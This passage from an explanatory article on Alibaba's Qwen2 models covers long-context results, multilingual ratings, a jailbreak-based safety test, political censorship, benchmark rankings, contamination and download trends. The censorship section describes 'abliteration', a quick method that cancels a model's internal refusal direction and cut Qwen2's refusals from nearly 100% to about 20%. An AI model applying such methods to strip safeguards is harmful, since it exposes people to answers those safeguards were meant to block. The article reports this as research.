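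Even in the simple search, Qwen2-72B found a single planted number only 56.4% of the time at 128K, down from 99.8% at 64K. This result is hard to reconcile with "flawlessly", although different software settings may explain part of the gap. The tasks are also artificial, and Hsieh and colleagues warn against preferring them to more realistic tests.

The fault seems to lie mostly in how the model handles positions. An, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024) that long distances between tokens are rare in training, because a distance of $i$ occurs only $L - i$ times in a text of $L$ tokens. Their method, STRING, replaces the longest third of the distances with shorter ones that were more common in training, while keeping the nearest 128 tokens in order. This raised Qwen2-72B's RULER score at 128K from 53.7 to 84.6, above GPT-4's,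 without retraining. Search tasks improved most, from 48.0 to 91.2, but question answering rose only from 47.2 to 52.2.

The next generation, Qwen2.5, did much better without this method. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists a RULER score of 88.4 at 128K tokens for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, though Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored only 55.1.

### Languages

Qwen listed 27 languages that it had added to the training data besides English and Chinese:

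| Region | Languages |
|---|---|
| Western Europe | German, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Dutch |
| Eastern and Central Europe | Russian, Czech, Polish |
| Middle East | Arabic, Persian, Hebrew, Turkish |
| East Asia | Japanese, Korean |
| South-East Asia | Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Lao, Burmese, Cebuano, Khmer, Tagalog |
| South Asia | Hindi, Bengali, Urdu |

South-East Asian languages are unusually well represented, while African languages such as Swahili are missing. The team also worked on code-switching, where a model slips into another language mid-answer, and reported a substantial reduction but gave no figures.

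For ten of the languages, the team had people rate answers from 1 to 5.

| Language | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.86 | 3.44 | 4.15 |
| French | 4.01 | 4.19 | 4.23 |
| Indonesian | 3.83 | 4.09 | 4.40 |
| Japanese | 3.63 | 3.68 | 3.85 |
| Korean | 4.14 | 4.24 | 4.23 |
| Portuguese | 3.97 | 3.86 | 4.09 |
| Russian | 4.15 | 4.27 | 4.25 |
| Spanish | 4.10 | 4.08 | 4.31 |
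| Thai | 3.75 | 4.11 | 4.01 |
| Vietnamese | 3.91 | 3.84 | 3.98 |
| Average | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.15 |

Qwen2-72B came within 0.05 of GPT-4 Turbo and was well ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which averaged 3.16. It was strongest in creative writing (4.36) and weakest in knowledge (3.41). The gap with GPT-4 Turbo means very little, because only one person rated each language and the team did not publish the number of questions. A single rater's taste could also account for much of the variation between languages.

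The ten languages also leave out Lao, Khmer, Burmese, Cebuano and Tagalog, where a model is most likely to fail because they have much less text online than French or Japanese. The team ran some multilingual benchmarks too, but published only averages over many languages, so the results don't show whether Qwen2 is useful in Khmer, for example.

The averages improved unevenly between generations:

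| Multilingual test (base models) | Qwen1.5-72B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | 66.4 | 70.0 | 76.6 |
| Understanding | 78.2 | 79.9 | 80.7 |
| Mathematics | 61.7 | 67.1 | 76.0 |
| Translation | 35.6 | 38.0 | 37.8 |

The largest gain, 14 points, was in mathematics. Much of it probably comes from better mathematics rather than better knowledge of the languages, because Qwen2-72B also gained 10 points on GSM8K, a similar test in English. Translation depends more directly on knowing the languages, and Qwen2-72B gained only 2 points there. That left it practically level with Llama-3-70B, which Meta had trained mainly on English.

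Leonard Lin, an outside developer who trains Japanese models, found in *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* (2024) that the 7B model's Japanese seemed the most fluent in its class. Japanese is not a neglected language, so this finding doesn't show how well Qwen2 handles Lao or Khmer.

### The safety test

The team tested safety with jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safeguards. It translated them into several languages and measured how often each model gave a harmful answer. The June results cover nine languages: Chinese, English, Arabic, Spanish, French, Korean, Portuguese, Thai and Vietnamese. In July the team published new figures without a breakdown by language.

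| Harmful answers (%) | GPT-4, June | Qwen2-72B, June | GPT-4, July | Qwen2-72B, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fraud | 3 | 2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Pornography | 27 | 31 | 23.6 | 22.9 |
| Privacy | 3 | 2 | 3.4 | 2.5 |

In June, Qwen wrote that Qwen2-72B performed "comparably to GPT-4" on safety, based on a significance test. A month later, the *Qwen2 Technical Report* said that it "performs better". The change came from the results on pornography requests, where Qwen2-72B went from 4 points behind GPT-4 to 0.7 points ahead. Mixtral-8x22B's rate of harmful responses to these requests also fell, from 39% to 34%. The rates fell for all three models, so the team had probably changed the prompts or the way it judged answers, but it did not explain the difference.

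A lead of 0.7 points is better described as "comparable". The June percentages for English and Chinese all match multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 prompts per category in each language. If the July test was of similar size, the lead amounts to about two answers out of 270.

The averages also don't show a weakness in English. In June, Qwen2-72B gave harmful answers to 63% of the English prompts about pornography (about 19 answers), compared with 37% (about 11) for GPT-4. It did better than GPT-4 in Korean (10% compared with 17%). The team left out Llama 3, its main open-weight competitor, because that model did not handle multilingual prompts well, but this does not explain why there was no comparison in English.

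No category covers weapons or cyberattacks, although some of the prompts about illegal activity may have included them. The test also counts only harmful answers, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

The team also did not report whether the safeguards survive further training. This matters more for an open-weight model like Qwen2 than for GPT-4, because anyone can change a downloaded copy of Qwen2, while OpenAI controls access to GPT-4. People can also start from the base model, which lacks the later training on written safety principles.

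### Chinese political topics

The safety test did not cover politics, where Qwen2 refuses many questions that most Western models answer. Lin ran Qwen2-7B-Instruct on a local machine and collected about 95 questions that it reliably refused in English. The questions were about the Tiananmen Square massacre and other protests, the Uyghurs, ways around China's internet censorship, and civil rights.

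When Lin asked the same questions in Chinese, the model refused over 80% fewer of them, but its answers were not necessarily more open. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, it refused in English, while in Chinese it called reports of the camps a complete lie. The size of the difference is also somewhat misleading because Lin chose questions that the model had refused in English. Questions chosen for refusals in Chinese might have shown a smaller gap or even the opposite.

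When Lin asked about the political status of Taiwan, the model answered that Taiwan "has never been a country", but in reply to "Tell me about Taiwan", it described the island as self-governed since 1949. Willison took this as a sign that the model was very sensitive to differences in prompts. Even the same question about the Uyghurs could produce a defence of government policy on one attempt and a refusal on the next.

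Lin then tried to remove the refusals with "abliteration", a method that finds a direction associated with refusing in a model's internal activity and cancels it. The work took a weekend and cut the refusal rate on these questions from nearly 100% to about 20%, with little effect on a general benchmark. Lin did not try it on harmful requests, but the result is a reason to doubt that Qwen2's other safeguards would stop a determined user. But the edited model was not much more informative about China, because its English answers now tended to repeat the official line it had already given in Chinese.

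The Dolphin models, which other developers trained from the Qwen2 base models, seemed to have few or none of these problems. This suggests that the refusals come mainly from instruction training and not from the pre-training text.

Chinese regulation gives Alibaba a strong reason to train its models this way. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* explains that developers must pass a security evaluation and register their algorithms with China's internet regulator before a public release. ChinaTalk compared chatbots on Hugging Face with those on Chinese platforms, where the regulator's rules apply more strictly. Lin's test shows that a downloaded model can refuse requests even when no platform filters its answers.

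Others have found similar differences between languages. The China Media Project asked a Qwen model only one question, whether negative foreign opinion of China was a national security risk, and got more evasive answers in English than in Chinese or Danish, according to Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba’s AI Bias Problem*. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in six languages. They found some censorship in all three groups, mostly fitted to the provider's home audience. They counted omissions as well as refusals, which may be why their result looks different from Lin's.

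Alibaba's later models seem to refuse less often. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in DeepSeek's R1, also tested Alibaba's QwQ-32B on 10,030 sensitive prompts. The model clearly refused only 13, mostly about Tiananmen, but that count excludes evasive answers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that 23% of four Chinese models' answers to political requests in Chinese were deflections, such as referring the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English.

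## How did the models rank, and how did Qwen become a leading family on Hugging Face?

In June 2024, Qwen2-72B was arguably the best open-weight model. It scored higher than Llama-3-70B on most benchmarks and ranked first on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. But developers built more new models on Llama than on Qwen that summer, and Qwen's total downloads did not pass Llama's until September 2025, two generations later.

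### Qwen2 against Llama 3

The *Qwen2 Technical Report* compares the base models on 21 tests. Qwen2-72B scored higher than Llama-3-70B on 18 of them, and Llama led by less than half a point on the other three. The table shows some of these results, along with scores for the instruction-tuned versions where the team tested them.

| Test | Subject | Llama-3-70B, base | Qwen2-72B, base | Llama-3-70B, Instruct | Qwen2-72B, Instruct |
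|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 79.5 | 84.2 | 82.0 | 82.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 52.8 | 55.6 | 56.2 | 64.4 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 36.3 | 37.9 | 41.9 | 42.4 |
| HellaSwag | Everyday common sense | 88.0 | 87.6 | – | – |
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 48.2 | 64.6 | 81.7 | 86.0 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 42.5 | 51.1 | 50.4 | 69.0 |
| C-Eval | Exam questions in Chinese | 65.2 | 91.0 | – | – |

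Qwen2's largest leads were in Chinese, programming and mathematics. After instruction training, its lead shrank from 16 points to 4 on HumanEval and nearly disappeared on MMLU, but doubled on MATH.

The result was different on the team's private English tests, where Llama-3-70B-Instruct averaged 74.1 and Qwen2-72B-Instruct 72.9. Llama was ahead in comprehension and programming, level in knowledge and behind in mathematics. The team suspected that Qwen2 had seen too little English text in pre-training and that its later training examples were too few and too similar. On the Chinese version, where the team did not test Llama, Qwen2-72B averaged 69.6, slightly more than GPT-4o's 68.9.

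Among the smaller models, Qwen2-7B-Instruct beat Llama-3-8B-Instruct on HumanEval (79.9 to 62.2) and MATH (52.9 to 30.0). But it did much worse than Llama on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, such as using a certain keyword. Qwen2-7B followed all the instructions in 54.7% of the prompts, compared with 72.1% for Llama-3-8B. Qwen's mixture-of-experts model scored 59.9%, and the two 70B-class models both scored about 77%.

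### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Companies choose the prompts and settings for their own tests, so their published scores are hard to compare. Hugging Face set up the Open LLM Leaderboard to run every model on the same questions in the same way.

On 11 June, four days after the release, Alibaba (2024) announced that Qwen2 had taken first place on the leaderboard. The Qwen2 entries may already have disappeared by then. In *What happened with qwen2 ratings?*, on the leaderboard's discussion page, NovNovikov complained that the entries were missing, though they had been there the day before. Another user had posted the scores on Twitter shortly before, on 10 June. A maintainer replied that the results-processing program seemed to have removed the entries, and that Llama-2-70B had the same problem. The maintainers closed the discussion when Qwen2 appeared on a new version of the leaderboard.

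That second version came out in late June. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that models had reached human level on several of the old tests, and that some models had probably trained on the questions or on very similar ones. The new version had six tests:

- MMLU-Pro, with ten possible answers per question where MMLU has four
- GPQA
- MuSR, puzzles of about 1,000 words, such as murder mysteries
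- the hardest level of MATH
- IFEval
- BBH, a set of 23 difficult reasoning and language tasks

Hugging Face also changed how it averaged the results. Someone who guesses on a four-choice test gets about 25% right, so a raw score of 25 shows no ability at all. The new scores start from the level of guessing:

$$\text{normalized score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{raw score} - \text{chance score}}{100 - \text{chance score}}$$

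Normalization turns a raw score of 40 on a four-choice test into 20, and it can reverse a ranking. In an example from Hugging Face, model A scores 0 on a test with open answers and 52 on a two-choice test, while model B scores 10 and 40. Model A has the better raw average, 26 against 25. But both models are only guessing on the two-choice test, and after normalization B leads by about 5 to 2.

Qwen2-72B-Instruct came first with an average of 43.02, ahead of Llama-3-70B-Instruct with 36.67. Part of the gap came from GPQA, where the instruction-tuned Llama scored 4.92, oddly far below its base model's 19.67. Had it matched the base model there, its average would have been about 39, still clearly behind Qwen2.

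Three more of the top ten at launch were Qwen models or built on one. Smaug-72B, which the American company Abacus.AI had built on the first-generation Qwen-72B, was sixth. The base and chat versions of Qwen1.5-110B were seventh and eighth. Hugging Face had started with a selection of well-known models and expected the order to change soon.

### Human votes and a later ranking

On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how widely people use open-weight models, tracked the highest-rated open model from each region on this site. The best Chinese model did not overtake the best American one until December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. So Qwen2-72B never led the open models in human votes, even though it led the leaderboard.

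Qwen2 had scored higher than Llama-3-70B on automated tests meant to approximate such votes, with 48.1 against 41.1 on Arena-Hard and 86.7 against 84.0 on MixEval. Llama's lead in the votes might have to do with English, since it also led on Qwen's private English tests. Long or neatly formatted answers are a less likely explanation, because Lambert and Brand used ratings that adjust for them.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which Qwen2-72B scores 122 and Llama-3-70B 121, practically a tie. According to Epoch AI's *Qwen2-72B*, the model ranked 6th of 59 tracked models, including proprietary ones, when it came out. By December 2026 it ranked 187th of 248, level with the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and the best model scored 173.

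### Had the models seen the test questions?

A model can do well on a test because the questions were in its training data. This is called contamination, and it is a particular risk with public benchmarks, which people copy all over the internet.

The Qwen team tried to remove text that overlapped with test questions before training. It deleted any training text that shared at least 13 tokens with a test question, in the same order but not necessarily next to each other, if those tokens made up at least 60% of the shorter of the two. After training, it applied a stricter check, flagging any test question that had 13 consecutive tokens in common with the training data. It then compared scores on the full tests with scores on the unflagged questions alone.

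| Test | Questions flagged | Qwen2-72B, all questions | Qwen2-72B, unflagged only | Qwen2-7B, all questions | Qwen2-7B, unflagged only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 75.0% | 86.0 | 87.0 | 79.9 | 87.8 |
| MultiPL-E | 37.7% | 69.2 | 69.2 | 59.1 | 58.9 |
| MATH | 31.7% | 69.0 | 74.6 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| MBPP | 29.6% | 80.2 | 79.7 | 67.2 | 69.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 11.6% | 64.4 | 65.6 | 44.1 | 46.5 |
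| MMLU | 11.2% | 82.3 | 83.2 | 70.5 | 71.3 |
| GSM8K | 0.7% | 93.2 | 92.8 | 85.7 | 85.6 |

Most scores rose when the flagged questions were removed, and the few that fell dropped by half a point or less. The team concluded that most of the flagged questions were false alarms, caused by common formulas and pieces of code, and that contamination had not affected the results much.

The first conclusion is plausible, since 13 tokens of code can be as little as a standard opening line. The second is harder to establish this way, because the flagged questions may be more difficult. The figures for MATH imply that Qwen2-72B solved about 57% of the flagged problems and 75% of the others. Longer problems are more likely to match something in the training data, and they may well be harder too. If so, having seen some of them could have raised the model's score on the flagged group while still leaving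 it below the score on the rest.

The check also misses reworded or translated questions. This matters for Qwen2 because earlier Qwen models generated some of its training text and could have paraphrased test questions. On HumanEval, the check left only 41 of 164 problems, so each one changes the score by more than 2 points. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis without the training data.

Newer and private questions are a better guide, but the results are mixed. Qwen2-72B scored 35.7 on LiveCodeBench, against 29.3 for Llama-3-70B. LiveCodeBench collects recent programming problems to avoid contamination, though some may still be older than Qwen2's training data. On the Qwen team's private programming questions, Llama led by 57.2 to 53.0. Qwen2's lead in programming is therefore less certain than its HumanEval score suggests. Its mathematics score, which contributed to its first place on the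 leaderboard, is open to similar doubt because the leaderboard's mathematics problems come from MATH.

### Downloads and derivative models

Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, counting their downloads and their derivatives, which are models that others make from them, for example by further training. They excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that differ only in file format.

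| Date | Measure | Qwen | Meta's Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Share of new derivatives | 1% | – |
| August 2024 | Share of new derivatives | – | 44% (its peak) |
| September 2025 | Total downloads | 325.4 million | 323.7 million |
| February 2026 | Share of new derivatives | 69% | 11% |
| March 2026 | Total downloads | 942.1 million | 476.0 million |

The first Qwen generation had only a few prominent derivatives, such as Smaug-72B. In December 2023, 57% of new derivatives were built on Mistral's models.

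It is harder to tell how much Qwen1.5 and Qwen2 changed this. Lambert and Brand write that Qwen became the main choice for derivatives as early as June 2024, the month of Qwen2's release. But elsewhere they attribute that month's spike mostly to spam and regard Qwen2.5, released in September, as the turning point. Still, when Hugging Face introduced its new leaderboard in June, it gave Llama 3 and Qwen2 as examples of the base models that people used most.

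Qwen2 did not stay popular for long, though. Lambert and Brand also list the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes, as of May 2026. Of these 70 places, Qwen2.5 models have 12 and Qwen3 models have 13. Qwen1.5 has none, and Qwen2 has one, a version that can also read images. Age alone does not explain this, because three Llama 2 models from 2023 are still on the lists.

Qwen's lead kept growing in 2026. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, more than Google's and Meta's combined. According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face's August report put the number at 151,448, which was 2.6 times Meta's total, with about 200 more appearing every day.

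The August report also put Qwen's Hugging Face downloads so far that year at about 2.045 billion, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), an article from CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body. News stories often used a larger number from Alibaba, 3 billion. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported this as a six-month total, while CCPIT describes it as the all-time total across all platforms. In either case, it is not comparable with the Hugging Face figures for Google and Meta.

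### What the counts miss

Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, so software that fetches a small model every time it runs an automatic test can add thousands of downloads without adding a new user. But a company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people. Hugging Face's numbers also exclude downloads from other sites, including Alibaba's own ModelScope, which is popular in China.

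Download totals also vary by source. AI World used data that accompanied *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) and put downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 at more than 500 million in 2025 alone. That is more than Lambert and Brand counted for all Llama models up to March 2026. Both sources still put Qwen ahead.

The number of derivatives also depends on the definition. In March 2026, Qwen had 113,000 by one definition and more than 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag counts. Many are not meaningfully new models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on home computers.

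Qwen's role looks smaller in data on actual use. OpenRouter is a service through which developers pay to use models that other companies host. In January 2026, DeepSeek's models processed 31% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter, and Xiaomi's processed 27%. These figures are also biased, since people who run a small Qwen model on their own computer don't need OpenRouter.

### Why Qwen took the lead

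Analysts usually attribute Qwen's popularity to its many sizes, its licences and its frequent releases. theCUBE Research adds that a popular family gains derivatives and tools, which make it easier to use and so attract more developers. These explanations are all plausible, but some fit the timing better than others.

The range of sizes probably matters most. Models below 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and Qwen has 44% of those. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as all the models from Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI and three Chinese companies combined. According to theCUBE Research, Qwen had about 55 times as many downloads as Moonshot, a Chinese company whose very large models get a lot of attention. But a wide range was not enough by itself, since Qwen1.5 already came in nine sizes and did not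 overtake Llama.

Qwen2's more relaxed licences for every size below 72B may partly explain Qwen's rise. But Llama became the leading family under Meta's own licence, which also has conditions, so developers evidently accepted some restrictions. Support in standard tools was probably necessary too, but Llama also had it.

Better benchmark scores had little effect on adoption at first. Qwen2 topped the leaderboard in June 2024, but Llama's share of new derivatives peaked two months later, after Meta released Llama 3.1 in July. The release of a new model from a family people already used seems to have mattered more than Qwen2's lead.

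Frequent releases fit the evidence better. Hugging Face (2026) found that interest in a model lasts about six weeks on average, which favours companies that keep releasing models. Alibaba released Qwen1.5, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 within eight months. Meta's next major generation, Llama 4, came out in April 2025, the same month as Qwen3, and did badly. Meta's share of open-model use on OpenRouter fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August. Meta's trouble clearly helped Qwen but can't be the whole explanation, because Google and Mistral also kept releasing models and gained little ground.

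Alibaba has since become less open with its largest models. In November 2026 it released Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, without publishing the weights, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported that Alibaba published the weights of that much smaller model in early December. If Qwen is popular on Hugging Face mainly because of its small models, keeping the largest one closed should reduce its downloads only slightly.
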